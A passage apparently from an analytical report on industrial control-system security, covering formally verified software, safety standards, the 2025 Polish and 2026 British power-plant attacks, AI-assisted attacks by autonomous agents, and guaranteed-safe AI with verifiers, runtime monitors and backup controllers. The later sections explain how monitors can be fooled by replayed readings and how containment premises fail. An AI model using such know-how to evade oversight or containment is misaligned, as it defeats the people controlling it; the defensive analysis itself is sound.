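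Boeing's engineers did the same for the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry people. In 2013 the red team could crash the original version or send it anywhere. The engineers first moved the existing mission software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself. They then split it into compartments with restricted links between them, rewrote the most critical parts, and left the camera software as it was. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a course in Arizona with a safety pilot on board, while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack damaged some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

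Before the changes, the same kind of red team had broken into every vehicle within six weeks, so the later team's failure in the same time is persuasive evidence that the changes helped. It is not proof, since another team might have succeeded with another week. The tests are also evidence that the engineers connected the verified parts correctly, which the proof could not show. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the argument from the proved components to the security of the whole aircraft as informal.

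The most useful result for a plant is that its owner doesn't have to verify everything. Triton was disguised as a log reader on a workstation that could also load programs into safety controllers. With a separating kernel, the log reader could run without permission to load anything. That would not have helped the Ukrainian companies in 2015, because their attackers had valid passwords. The quadcopter would also have obeyed a message with the right credentials. HACMS addressed this in its last phase by adding a geofence, a small verified program that overrides any command to leave a permitted area, whoever sent it. The geofence sets a limit in software as the orifice does in steel, but it relies on the processor and a position reading.

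### What the proofs assume and what they cost

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which the kernel's proof depends. The hardware must work as the model predicts and must not have been tampered with. The proof assumes, without checking, that about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct. It also assumes that no device misuses direct memory access, which lets a component such as a network card write to memory without involving the processor. A corrupted driver for such a card could overwrite the kernel, so the system's builders must either verify the driver or use hardware that restricts the card's access to memory.

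The proof that secrets do not leak also leaves out timing channels, as the developers acknowledge. Programs on one processor share its cache, a small fast memory, and a program can sometimes infer what another has been reading from how quickly its own data arrive. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, was still doing preparatory work for a proof that would cover these channels. For a controller, such leaks matter less than sabotage, which the integrity proof addresses, but the timing of a cryptographic program could reveal the key that authenticates commands.

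HACMS excluded the same things from its tests. The red team was not allowed to touch the aircraft or attack its hardware, and jamming the radio did not count. Neither the proof nor the trials therefore cover a supplier who tampers with a chip or a technician who tampers with the equipment by hand.

Experience with CompCert, another verified program, suggests looking for the remaining errors in code that the proof does not cover and in the proof's assumptions. CompCert is a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and it comes with a proof that its translation is correct. Fisher and colleagues report that the programming-language researcher John Regehr stress-tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not yet cover and in the model of the hardware. Six years of processor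 time spent testing the verified core turned up none of the errors that Regehr had found in every other compiler.

Formal methods can eliminate debugging only for the part of a system that has been proved. Somebody still has to test the drivers, the boot code and the wiring. This is a reason to discount the claim, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*, that formal methods cost more at the start but practically eliminate debugging.

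Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took two person-years, and proving it correct took eleven, plus nine for research on the tools. The proof had about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code. It also has to be extended for each type of processor and each new feature. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, proved in June 2026 that the version of the kernel for machines that run critical and less critical real-time tasks together is correct on RISC-V processors. It finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors only in August. Proofs can also restrict how the kernel is used. Until 2026, anyone who wanted the guarantee against leaks had to set each program's share of processor time before the system started and could not change it while the system ran.

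AI is now reducing the labour of writing proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reported that AI agents had proved key security properties of the Signal messenger's cryptographic library, down to the machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, more than thirteen times as many as in the seL4 proof that HACMS used. A small program checks those lines, so no one has to read them, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. As proofs get cheaper, owners will be able to afford them for ordinary control software, and errors in the proofs' assumptions will make up a growing share of the remaining risk.

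### Safety and security standards

IEC 61511, which applies the general safety standard IEC 61508 to process plants such as refineries, has required a security risk assessment of every SIS since its 2016 edition, a year before Triton. The owner must identify the system's weaknesses, the threats that could exploit them, the possible consequences and any further protection needed. This includes looking for a badly placed workstation, but the standard leaves the method to the owner and sets no numerical target.

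IEC 61508 itself is weaker on this point. The current second edition, published in 2010, calls for a security threat analysis if the hazard analysis finds that malicious action is reasonably foreseeable. An engineer can therefore omit the threat analysis after deciding that nobody would attack the plant. An IEC committee has spent years on a third edition, but most safety controllers now in service are certified under the second edition or the first.

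The central idea of the IEC 62443 series on control system security is to divide a plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and to let them communicate only through defined conduits. A refinery could put its SIS in one zone and allow a single conduit that carries readings out. Where possible, NCSC recommends also restricting communication within a zone, so that a sensor can communicate only with its own controller. Equipment at the conduit can also allow requests to read a value while blocking commands to change one. Encryption complicates this, because the equipment must decrypt messages before it can inspect them.

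Dividing a network into zones means that an attacker who takes over one system does not automatically gain control of the next. Zones require equipment and continual upkeep of the rules for traffic between them, and an attacker can still use any conduit that the plant needs for its work. Industroyer's makers did roughly that when they took over a computer connected to both the office and control networks.

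The safety and security standards both grade systems from 1 to 4, so their grades are easily confused. The safety grades in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 are ranges of the probability of failure on demand (PFD), while the security levels in IEC 62443 describe the kind of attacker a zone should withstand.

| Grade | Safety integrity level: average PFD | Security level: attacker to withstand |
|---|---|---|
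| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | Sophisticated attack with extensive resources and strong motivation |

Specialists disagree about whether to combine accidents and attacks into one number. *Cyber LOPA* includes both in the same calculation. One argument for this is that leaving attacks out is also an estimate. If a certificate gives a PFD of 0.0005 that excludes sabotage, it implies that the probability of sabotage is zero, which is not credible after Triton.

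Others doubt that the number is meaningful. Fisher and colleagues observe that the safety industry can quantify the risk of failures because it assumes they are random and independent, whereas an informed adversary can drive a system into its failure modes. NIST likewise advises engineers to plan for "what can happen rather than what is likely to happen".

A short calculation supports the doubters. An SIS with an accidental PFD of 0.0005 is in safety grade 3. If one analyst guesses a 0.0001 chance that it contains a malicious program when the plant needs protection, the total is about 0.0006 and the grade stands. If another analyst guesses 0.01, the total is 0.0105 and the same equipment drops to grade 1. One known attack is too little evidence to settle which analyst is right. The combined figure is useful for comparing designs, but an owner should not present it as the plant's accident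 rate. The owner can instead state the accident rate for natural causes alongside a list of the worst events that someone in control of every programmable device could cause. That list would not include bursting from overfeeding for the vessel with the orifice and the working relief valve.

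## Attacks on Polish and British power plants, and what AI changes for attackers

On 29 December 2025, in snow and freezing weather, attackers tried to destroy control equipment and data at about 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. They demanded no ransom. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, compares the attacks to arson. The attackers stopped one turbine, at the smaller of the two heat and power plants. They reached it through a private cellular network meant for grid equipment, a route CERT Polska had not seen attackers use before.

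### The wind and solar farms and the large heat plant

At each wind or solar farm, the attackers entered the substation that joins the farm to the grid. Nobody works at these substations, so staff and suppliers log in from elsewhere through a device that serves as both firewall and VPN gateway. In every case, the device's login page was open to the internet and required only a password. Some of the devices had also gone long periods with serious software flaws, and the industry commonly uses the same accounts and passwords at many sites. The farms were therefore on the third step of the isolation scale, which covers firewalled networks with remote access.

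The attackers then disabled whatever they could reach, partly with automated scripts. They loaded corrupted firmware into some remote terminal units (RTUs), erased the files on others, and shut down protection relays in two cases. They also changed the serial converters' passwords and set their network addresses to unreachable ones, so that engineers could not easily repair the settings. Most of this worked because the devices still had their default passwords. Where an operator's display computer had a different password, the attackers failed to guess it and the computer kept working.

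The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating because the attackers, unlike those in Ukraine in 2015, had not opened the breakers first. CERT Polska thinks the attackers in Poland had enough access to interrupt generation too. Its analysis found that the Polish grid would have stayed stable that day even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

The larger heat plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Intruders had been stealing passwords and studying its control systems since the spring, although CERT Polska could not fully confirm that they were the same people who attacked in December. On 29 December the attackers used the plant's own system for managing computers to distribute a wiper. Antivirus software did not recognise it, but another security program had placed canary files on the computers, which nobody has any reason to change. When the wiper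 began to alter these files, the program stopped it on more than 100 machines. A modified version failed later that day, but the attackers did overwrite parts of the disks on a server by hand.

CERT Polska concludes that one group carried out all the attacks. The hijacked servers and routers the attackers used largely match those of a group that security companies call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. The US government links that group to Russia's FSB security service. The match is good evidence but not conclusive, because two groups can hijack the same routers.

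### From a wind farm to a turbine's controllers

The smaller heat plant serves about 50,000 residents. At about 7 a.m. on 29 December, its steam turbine and process water treatment system stopped. Maintenance was under way, so the staff assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake and told CERT Polska only for its information. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks and investigated anyway. Without the staff's report, the incident might have been recorded as a contractor's error, much as specialists had mistaken the first Triton shutdown for a hardware fault.

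The investigation took more than three months. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the harmful commands came from a device inside the plant, a PLC with a built-in cellular modem. The attackers had damaged its storage, and a laboratory could recover nothing from it. The investigators first suspected that someone had connected the PLC to the internet by mistake, but a check of devices of that type on Polish internet addresses ruled this out. They then learned that the PLC's SIM card belonged to a private network run by the regional grid operator.

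Such a network, known as a private APN, uses ordinary mobile phone masts, but the mobile company keeps its traffic apart from the internet and admits only certain SIM cards. The grid operator used one to exchange readings and commands with power plants and substations. One of the wind farms had a cellular router on the same network.

The attackers already controlled the wind farm's firewall, and they logged in to the router from there. They used the router to relay their traffic into the private network, where they searched for other devices and found the heat plant's PLC. Its administration page accepted connections from the private network and still had the default password. The attackers switched on a remote login service and used the PLC as a second relay into the plant. The PLC was connected to the SCADA system and to the equipment that ran the plant's main processes.

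| Date | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| From 18 December | Searched the private network, entered the plant, and tried twice, three days apart, to log in to the plant's main firewall. Both attempts failed. |
| 21 December, a Sunday | Scanned the plant's network for controllers, cameras and remote-access services |
| 22 December | Tried to log in to two computers, apparently without success |
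| 25 December | Connected to three Siemens PLCs, probably to study them |
| 29 December, about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m. | Stopped the PLCs and disabled communication equipment |

On the last morning the attackers put the Siemens PLCs into stop mode and set passwords that kept the operators from restarting them. A script made seven serial converters and three network switches unreachable. The attackers also tried several motor drives but failed to reach some because they looked for the administration page on the wrong port.

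The staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. They reset the PLCs to their factory settings and loaded backup copies of the control programs. This shortened the outage but erased the PLCs' logs. No customer lost heat or electricity.

To send a stop command, the attackers only needed to know which controllers mattered, not how a steam turbine works. Stuxnet's makers, by contrast, had to learn how many centrifuges stood in each stage of a cascade. The attack's simplicity also limited the harm, because the turbine was left intact and anyone with a backup of the programs could restart it.

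Before they left, the attackers corrupted the PLC they had used as a relay and reset the wind farm's router and firewall. This nearly hid their route, but the router ran an older version of its software that kept a record of logins even after a factory reset, and a laboratory recovered that record.

### The serial rule and the administration port

To guard against an attack from a wind farm, the grid operator required all communication between its network and a farm's RTU to pass over a serial link, in a protocol made for readings and switching commands. An intruder at the farm could still send false readings, but would find it much harder to get into the operator's computers. The wind farm complied, and a serial cable ran from its RTU to the cellular router.

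The router also had an administration port, through which engineers change its settings, and the operator had set no rule for this port. At this farm, a network cable connected the port to the farm's internal network, behind the firewall that the attackers later took over. The installer had changed the default password, and CERT Polska could not determine whether the attackers obtained the new one or exploited a flaw. Once they controlled the router, the serial link did not keep them out of the private network, because the router was part of it.

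The operator had in effect listed the ways a wind farm could influence the grid's control system. The list covered the process data but left out the connection needed to maintain the equipment. The engineers' laptops were a similar gap in the isolation of the Natanz plant. A model of the process does not need to include a maintenance port, so someone who derives the boundary from the model will probably overlook it.

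Any device on the private network could connect to any other, which was a more general weakness. A grid operator needs each site to communicate with the control centre, but a wind farm doesn't need to connect to a heat plant's PLC. On a network of 200 sites, the operator needs 200 connections, but letting every site reach every other allows another 200 × 199/2 = 19,900.

Suppose that each site has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one break-in among the 200 is then

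1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.87,

so a careful plant would very probably share its network with an intruder within a year. Real sites are not independent, because installers reuse passwords. The plant's safety would still depend on the defences of 199 neighbours that it cannot inspect. A setting called client isolation, which stops devices on the network from connecting to one another, would remove those 19,900 paths and leave the control centre as the only shared danger.

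CERT Polska surveyed organisations with such networks and found that unrestricted connections were common in Poland, and it believes they are widespread abroad too. It advises plants to switch on client isolation, and to trust a private cellular network no more than the internet if they cannot check how someone else has configured it. It also advises them to put a firewall between the cellular device and the control network, and to allow only the connections they need.

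The heat plant's firewall withstood the attackers' login attempts, but it covered only the connection that the owner knew about. The PLC's modem was another way in, as the consultant's data line had been at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2003.

### The British shutdown of July 2026

Far less is publicly known about a British case. In August 2026 the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had taken a small power plant offline for four days in July (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed a cyber incident at a small generator. He called the generator "tiny" and said that nobody lost power (Envirotec, 2026, *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days*).

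Security Buzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings* notes that officials have published no technical account of the attack, so it is not publicly known how the hackers got in. They may have reached a controller on the internet or used a remote-access connection. It is also unclear whether they stopped the machinery or staff shut it down as a precaution after finding an intruder. Without these details, outsiders cannot yet tell where the plant falls on the scale of isolation, and other owners cannot learn which defence failed.

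The attribution to Iran is also weak, though Iranian involvement is plausible. Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports* credits it to the Telegraph and the Financial Times, and the government has not publicly blamed anyone. *UK power facility disabled for days after suspected state-linked cyberattack* (Jones, 2026) says officials confirmed a link to Iranian hackers, which goes further than the official statements that other outlets quote. Iran had a possible motive, because Britain had let the United States use British bases for "defensive" operations against Tehran (The Irish Times, *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant*, 2026). But Iran was also the first suspect in the Triton case, where the evidence later pointed to Moscow.

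A government source told the Telegraph that the plant was too small for the rules on mandatory reporting of cyberattacks. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's NCSC still learned of the incident. The Polish investigation supports asking small plants to report unexplained stoppages as well as confirmed attacks, because CERT Polska found the route through the cellular network only after a plant reported what it thought was a contractor's mistake.

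American water utilities suffered worse physical effects that month from a cruder attack. From 27 July, utilities in at least seven states reported that someone had changed the passwords and network addresses of their PLCs. These controllers were connected directly to the internet, the last step on the isolation scale. According to US agencies cited by Security Buzz, the effects included flooding, loss of water pressure and warnings to boil drinking water. The attackers in Poland had used the same method on serial converters, but it is too simple to show who was responsible. No public evidence connects the American attacks with the British one.

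The British government's 2026 risk register puts the chance of a serious cyberattack on domestic infrastructure within two years at 5 to 25 per cent. This is a rough official estimate of the rate of successful attacks, the number missing from the layer calculation. It covers the whole country, and its upper end is five times its lower end, so it is of little use to the owner of a single plant.

### AI in real attacks

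An attacker has to find a target, get in, learn how the equipment works and write the tools for the attack. AI can reduce the time and expertise that each step takes. In an early example from the Polish attacks, the wiper used at the manufacturing company included a function that CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote, because its style differs from the rest of the code and its comments make no sense. The function overwrote scattered pieces of each file, apparently to save time, but so inefficiently that overwriting whole files would have been faster.

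By the following summer, attackers were using AI against industrial controllers. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies issued advisory AA26-231A (NSA, 2026). The advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), describes attackers who search the internet for exposed Siemens controllers and probe them with AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, settings and program. The targets include some of Siemens's safety controllers and the two controller families that Stuxnet attacked.

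The agencies believe the attackers are studying particular plants and refining their tools to prepare for later disruption, but report no damage from this activity. They write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to build such tools, but do not say by how much. The scripts also rely on default passwords, known flaws and a public software library that already handles the controllers' protocol, whereas the makers of Triton had to reconstruct an unpublished protocol themselves. AI has made it easier to assemble such scripts, but a controller that nobody can reach from outside is as safe from the AI-written scripts as from earlier ones.

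*Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, published by the Swiss NCSC on 24 November 2026, reports Switzerland's first confirmed cases of AI agents carrying out parts of an attack themselves. The attackers used publicly available agents that look for weaknesses, choose a method of attack, check the result and plan the next step. If a defence blocks one known method, the agents try another. The number of such agents on the internet had almost doubled since October.

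The agency at first wrote that every attack it knew of had succeeded. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, said that four of five attacks had succeeded, according to *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026). Three of the five attacks were on infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. There were no major outages, and nobody knows who was responsible.

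Four successes out of five probably overstates AI agents' success rate, because victims are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. The agency describes only compromised IT systems, and nothing it has published shows that an agent reached a controller. The agents got in through easily guessed passwords and known flaws, as human attackers do, but often much faster.

According to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*, an announcement from November 2026, Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents connected with such infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believes that states were behind about three-quarters of them. Because states can already pay for experts, cheaper attacks would matter more to other attackers, but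 they would also make sites as small as the British generator worth a state's effort.

In the Triton example, attackers control both the control system and the SIS. If AI made successful attacks ten times as frequent, the accident rate in that example would rise from one in 1,000 years to one in 100 years. A relief valve would still reduce the rate by the same factor as before.

### Booz Allen's laboratory tests

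Real attacks rarely show how fast an AI agent could work or how much help it had. Booz Allen, a US consultancy that works on cybersecurity, measured this in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. They found their way through unfamiliar industrial systems, changed their approach when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, they went from a compromised device at the edge of the network to the control network in just over 16 minutes.

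The 16 minutes begin after the break-in, so they leave out the part of the attack that a good firewall or a second login check would hinder. Eight scenarios is also a small sample. Even if the models had only a 69 per cent chance of success in each, they would succeed in all eight about one time in 20. And because no defence stopped the models in any scenario, the results don't show which defences would.

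The result still weakens the common reassurance that industrial systems are too unusual for an outsider to work out quickly. Getting into an isolated system may never have been the slow part. In Poland the attackers began to search the private cellular network on 18 December and were apparently inside the heat plant's systems the same day. They then spent eleven days studying the plant and waiting for the wider attack.

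Those eleven days gave the defenders their best chance. Suppose that staff check a network for intruders once a day, and that each check has a 20 per cent chance of finding anyone who is there at the time. Over eleven days, the chance of finding the intruder is

1 − 0.8¹¹ = 0.91.

An agent that completes the whole attack in an hour has a 1 in 24 chance of being present during a check. The chance of catching it in time is 0.2/24, or less than 1 per cent. Idaho National Laboratory counted dozens of traces that attackers left before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine and before Triton. Such traces help only if defenders have time to act on them. Against a fast attack, a defence has to respond automatically, as the canary files did at the large Polish heat plant.

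Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. ExecutiveBiz reports that the company released an earlier study of AI attackers together with a new product for defending against them, and called for enforceable deadlines for infrastructure operators to show they are ready. Such deadlines would bring it customers. This doesn't justify dismissing the measurements, but a laboratory with no commercial interest in the results should repeat them.

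### What defenders gain from AI

The defensive product plants false signals in a network to lure an attacker's AI away from real systems and into places where the owner can watch it and cut it off. In Booz Allen's own controlled test, which gave AI-assisted attackers two hours for each attempt, coordinated decoys cut what the company calls attacker coverage by more than 95 per cent. The attackers in the test may not have been looking for decoys, and attackers who obtain the product can train their agents to recognise them.

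The principle is sound, though, and suits industrial networks particularly well. A plant's controllers exchange the same few kinds of message with the same few computers for years. No engineer has any reason to connect to a decoy controller, so a connection to one is nearly always hostile or a mistake worth investigating. A decoy also works against an attack that finishes in minutes, if it can trigger a block without waiting for a person. An automatic block must not cut off a controller that the process needs, so engineers have to decide beforehand what the system may disconnect.

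Defenders can use AI in other ways. The Swiss agency notes that security testers use the same kinds of agent as attackers, so an owner can look for default passwords and forgotten connections before an attacker does. After years without success, analysts used AI to help them understand fast16. AI agents also now write machine-checked proofs that would once have taken experts years.

Whether these gains keep up with the attackers' depends largely on how fast an owner can act on them. Suppose a manufacturer discloses a flaw and releases a patch on the same day, and attackers need 30 days to build a working tool. A plant that installs the patch at its next planned outage, 60 days later, is exposed for 30 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the plant is exposed for 59 days. A plant that installs patches after 20 days was never exposed before, but is now exposed for 19. Faster attackers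 therefore do the most harm to owners who used to patch quickly enough. Their speed makes no difference for a controller with a default password, since attackers could always get in at once.

The Swiss agency now advises organisations to install critical patches on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. Offices can often do that. A plant can patch the gateway at the edge of its network that quickly if staff can manage without remote access for an hour, but it can rarely do the same for the controllers behind the gateway. AI can find a flaw in such a controller and write a patch in an afternoon, but the plant may then have to wait weeks for the next planned outage to install it.

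## Safety proofs that assume a controlled environment, and guaranteed-safe AI

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for proving mathematically that an AI system will stay within set safety limits. The proof is about a model of the system's surroundings, so it holds in a real plant only while the plant behaves as the model allows. A closed facility is much easier to model accurately than the open world, so physical closure appeals to people who want such proofs. The attacks on power grids, a refinery and an enrichment plant are evidence of how these models can fail.

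### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. It produces either a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation, and outsiders can audit the result.

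Suppose an AI system controls the feed valve of a pressure vessel. The world model would contain the equation that links the valve's position to the pressure, with ranges for the supply pressure and the temperature. The specification might be that the pressure never exceeds 20 bar. Whenever the AI proposes to move the valve, the verifier looks for a proof that the pressure stays at or below 20 bar in every outcome the model allows, and it blocks the movement if it can't find one. This check doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI chose the movement.

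Dalrymple and colleagues want safety proofs because testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. They point out that users bypassed ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it over several months.

Under their definition, the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification. The paper ranks world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (the specification holds in every possible world). A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1. Causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law are at level 4. Engineers can write a model at the top of this scale by hand if the operating environment is "known or controllable", as they have done for aircraft controllers. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone could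 do so for an AI that deals with human users or the world economy.

A closed facility is controllable by design, but the guaranteed-safe AI framework does not require one, and Dalrymple and colleagues leave open what containment an AI should have. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), by their colleague Nora Ammann, describes the approach as a way to contain a powerful AI securely and still get useful work from it. Ammann thinks the approach best suits fields with solid science and little chaos, and gives the control of electrical grids as an example.

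### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through a £59 million programme, which began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a verifying "gatekeeper".

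The plan has changed. In November 2025 the programme cancelled a competition to train specialised AI models. Its director, David Dalrymple, told ARIA in an interview (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the same abilities. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million. Dalrymple now advises the programme, and Ammann has succeeded him as director.

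In the programme's new thesis (*Safeguarded AI*, May 2026), Ammann writes that the programme changed because AI advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. Industrial processes and energy remain later aims, and the first-round projects on physical systems, such as one on drug supply chains, will run to their planned end. The programme may therefore finish without putting an AI with a safety proof in charge of a working plant.

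Cybersecurity is a reasonable place to start because proofs about software already work. But starting there means that the hardest premises, those about the physical surroundings, will probably go untested for some time.

### What a proof inherits from its premises

Let A be the statement that every premise of a proof holds for a year. The walls keep out what they should, the sensors report accurately, and the controllers run the approved programs. The proof limits P(harm | A), the probability of harm if A is true. The total probability of harm is

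P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A).

Neither P(A) nor P(harm | not A) can exceed 1, so

P(harm) ≤ P(harm | A) + P(not A).

If the chance of a breach is 1 per cent a year and the proof limits the risk without a breach to 10⁻⁶, the bound on the total risk is 0.010001. If the verification team spends years improving the proof to 10⁻⁹, the bound falls to 0.010000001, a reduction of about one part in 10,000.

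This bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every breach ends in harm. If a relief valve or some other safeguard prevents harm in 99 breaches out of 100, the risk is about 0.0001, which is still 100 times the figure in the original proof. The owner should therefore spend any further money on making breaches rarer or less harmful rather than on improving the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a world model can be wrong, and give a formula for it. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

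(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year. Even if ε is one in a billion, the guarantee over a year is only 97 per cent. Over a single day it is 99.99 per cent, which supports the paper's suggestion to deploy an AI for a limited time and verify it again before it continues.

It is hard to find a value for ε. A month without errors is some evidence about sticking valves and noisy sensors, but very little about an attacker. Stuxnet's valve attack waited for about a month while the plant ran normally, so a clean record would have been no evidence that the next step was safe.

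The same problem affects P(not A). Suppose a facility has 100 possible ways in, where 99 are sound and one has a default password. A fault that affects one of them at random has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the weak one, but an attacker who can try all 100 will always find it, even if the other 99 are strengthened. The probability of a breach also depends on whether anyone wants to attack that year.

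An attacker also raises P(harm | not A), the probability of harm when A does not hold. When the Slammer worm breached the network at Davis-Besse by accident, the reactor's protection kept working. Stuxnet's makers chose a breach that let them reach the centrifuges. Averaging over accidental breaches will therefore underestimate this probability for deliberate ones.

### Likely disturbances and every possible disturbance

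A proof can avoid guessing what an attacker will do if it covers everything he is able to do. A small water tank shows the difference. Every minute, its controller removes a tenth of any deviation from the normal level, and changes in the inflow move the level by up to 1 centimetre in either direction. If x is the deviation in centimetres and w the disturbance, then

xₖ₊₁ = 0.9xₖ + wₖ, with −1 ≤ wₖ ≤ 1.

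The tank overflows at 8 centimetres above normal. If the disturbances are independent and every value in the range is equally likely, they mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the level is then about 1.3 centimetres, and the probability of an overflow in any given minute is less than one in 80 million.

Suppose an attacker controls the inflow but can only vary it within the same range. He adds a full centimetre every minute. Starting from the normal level, the deviation after k minutes is 10(1 − 0.9ᵏ), which passes 8 after 16 minutes, although no individual disturbance was unusual. The first proof is correct for random disturbances, but it does not cover disturbances chosen by an attacker.

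The same equation can prove the stronger result that the deviation stays below 10 centimetres for any sequence of disturbances. An owner who builds the tank wall 2 centimetres higher no longer has to know whether the weather or an attacker is changing the inflow.

Guaranteed-safe AI allows proofs of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a model can list a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier must then check that the specification holds for each one. They propose this mainly for human behaviour, which is too complex to predict. Ammann calls the general method sound overapproximation. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature is imprecise, but a proof can rely on it as long as the limit is correct.

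Zou (2026) observes in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that modern world models are good at learning statistical regularities, but operating assumptions and safety constraints often stay outside the model. A model trained on a plant's operating records would learn how the inflow usually varies, but not what someone could do with the inflow valve, unless an engineer added that.

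Even the stronger proof assumes that the attacker stays within the range. If he can also rewrite the controller's program, the factor of 0.9 is no longer guaranteed and the tank can overflow. The engineer could include a rewritten program in the model, but the verifier would then find no proof for any tank height, and the owner would have to add an overflow pipe.

The main trade-off in using closure for a proof is how many possible influences to list. A short list makes strong results provable, but a single missing influence invalidates them, so a longer list is safer to rely on even though it proves less. The fixed orifice and relief valve on the pressure vessel avoid this trade-off because their guarantee holds for every possible controller program, but no such device can keep a city supplied with electricity.

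### The premises that attackers broke

Proofs about an industrial process usually need at least five premises, and attackers have broken all five.

| Premise | What the proof takes for granted | An attack that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Only the influences in the model reach the process | Poland, 2025: attackers entered a heat plant through a private cellular network |
| Measurements | Sensor readings describe the real process | Stuxnet's valve attack: the controller worked from a 21-second recording |
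| Program integrity | Controllers run the program that the engineers approved | Triton, 2017: malware changed the memory of safety controllers |
| Independent layers | The failure of one protective layer leaves the others intact | Triton, 2017: the same attackers had access to the control system and the SIS |
| Recovery | Operators can return the process to a safe state | Ukraine, 2015: attackers disabled the converters needed to close the breakers remotely |

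Verification also depends on the verifier's computer calculating correctly, and fast16 shows that attackers have corrupted engineering calculations too. Small proof-checking programs are easier to protect than a large simulator, but the numbers in the world model often come from a simulator.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend supplementing the proof with a monitor that compares the plant with the world model while the AI is running, and a trusted backup that takes over if the two disagree. Ammann describes a design in which the AI may act only while a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. At each step, the verifier checks whether two more steps under the AI could take the system beyond the point of recovery. If so, the backup takes over at the next step.

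The monitor and the backup both protect well against an unintentional error in the model. Against an attacker, they depend on premises in the table. The monitor needs true readings, because an attacker could replay a recording of normal operation that would match the model perfectly. The backup has to be out of the attacker's reach, and the SIS at Petro Rabigh was not. An owner who adds a monitor and a backup should therefore give them their own sensors, wiring and passwords. Otherwise one intrusion can defeat both the AI's proof and the precautions against its failure.

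### Were these systems simply badly isolated?

A supporter of closed facilities can object that most of these plants were never closed. They had weak remote logins, badly configured networks or default passwords. On this view, the attacks show that the owners were careless, and a facility built from the start to contain a dangerous AI would be much more secure.

ARIA makes a similar distinction in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), its call for cybersecurity projects. It argues that defenders can win in "pure cyber", where attacks consist only of data sent to running code, because a proof can rule out all unintended behaviour. Pure cyber excludes social engineering, misconfiguration, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that attacks without phishing, social engineering or compromised suppliers account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of all cyberattacks.

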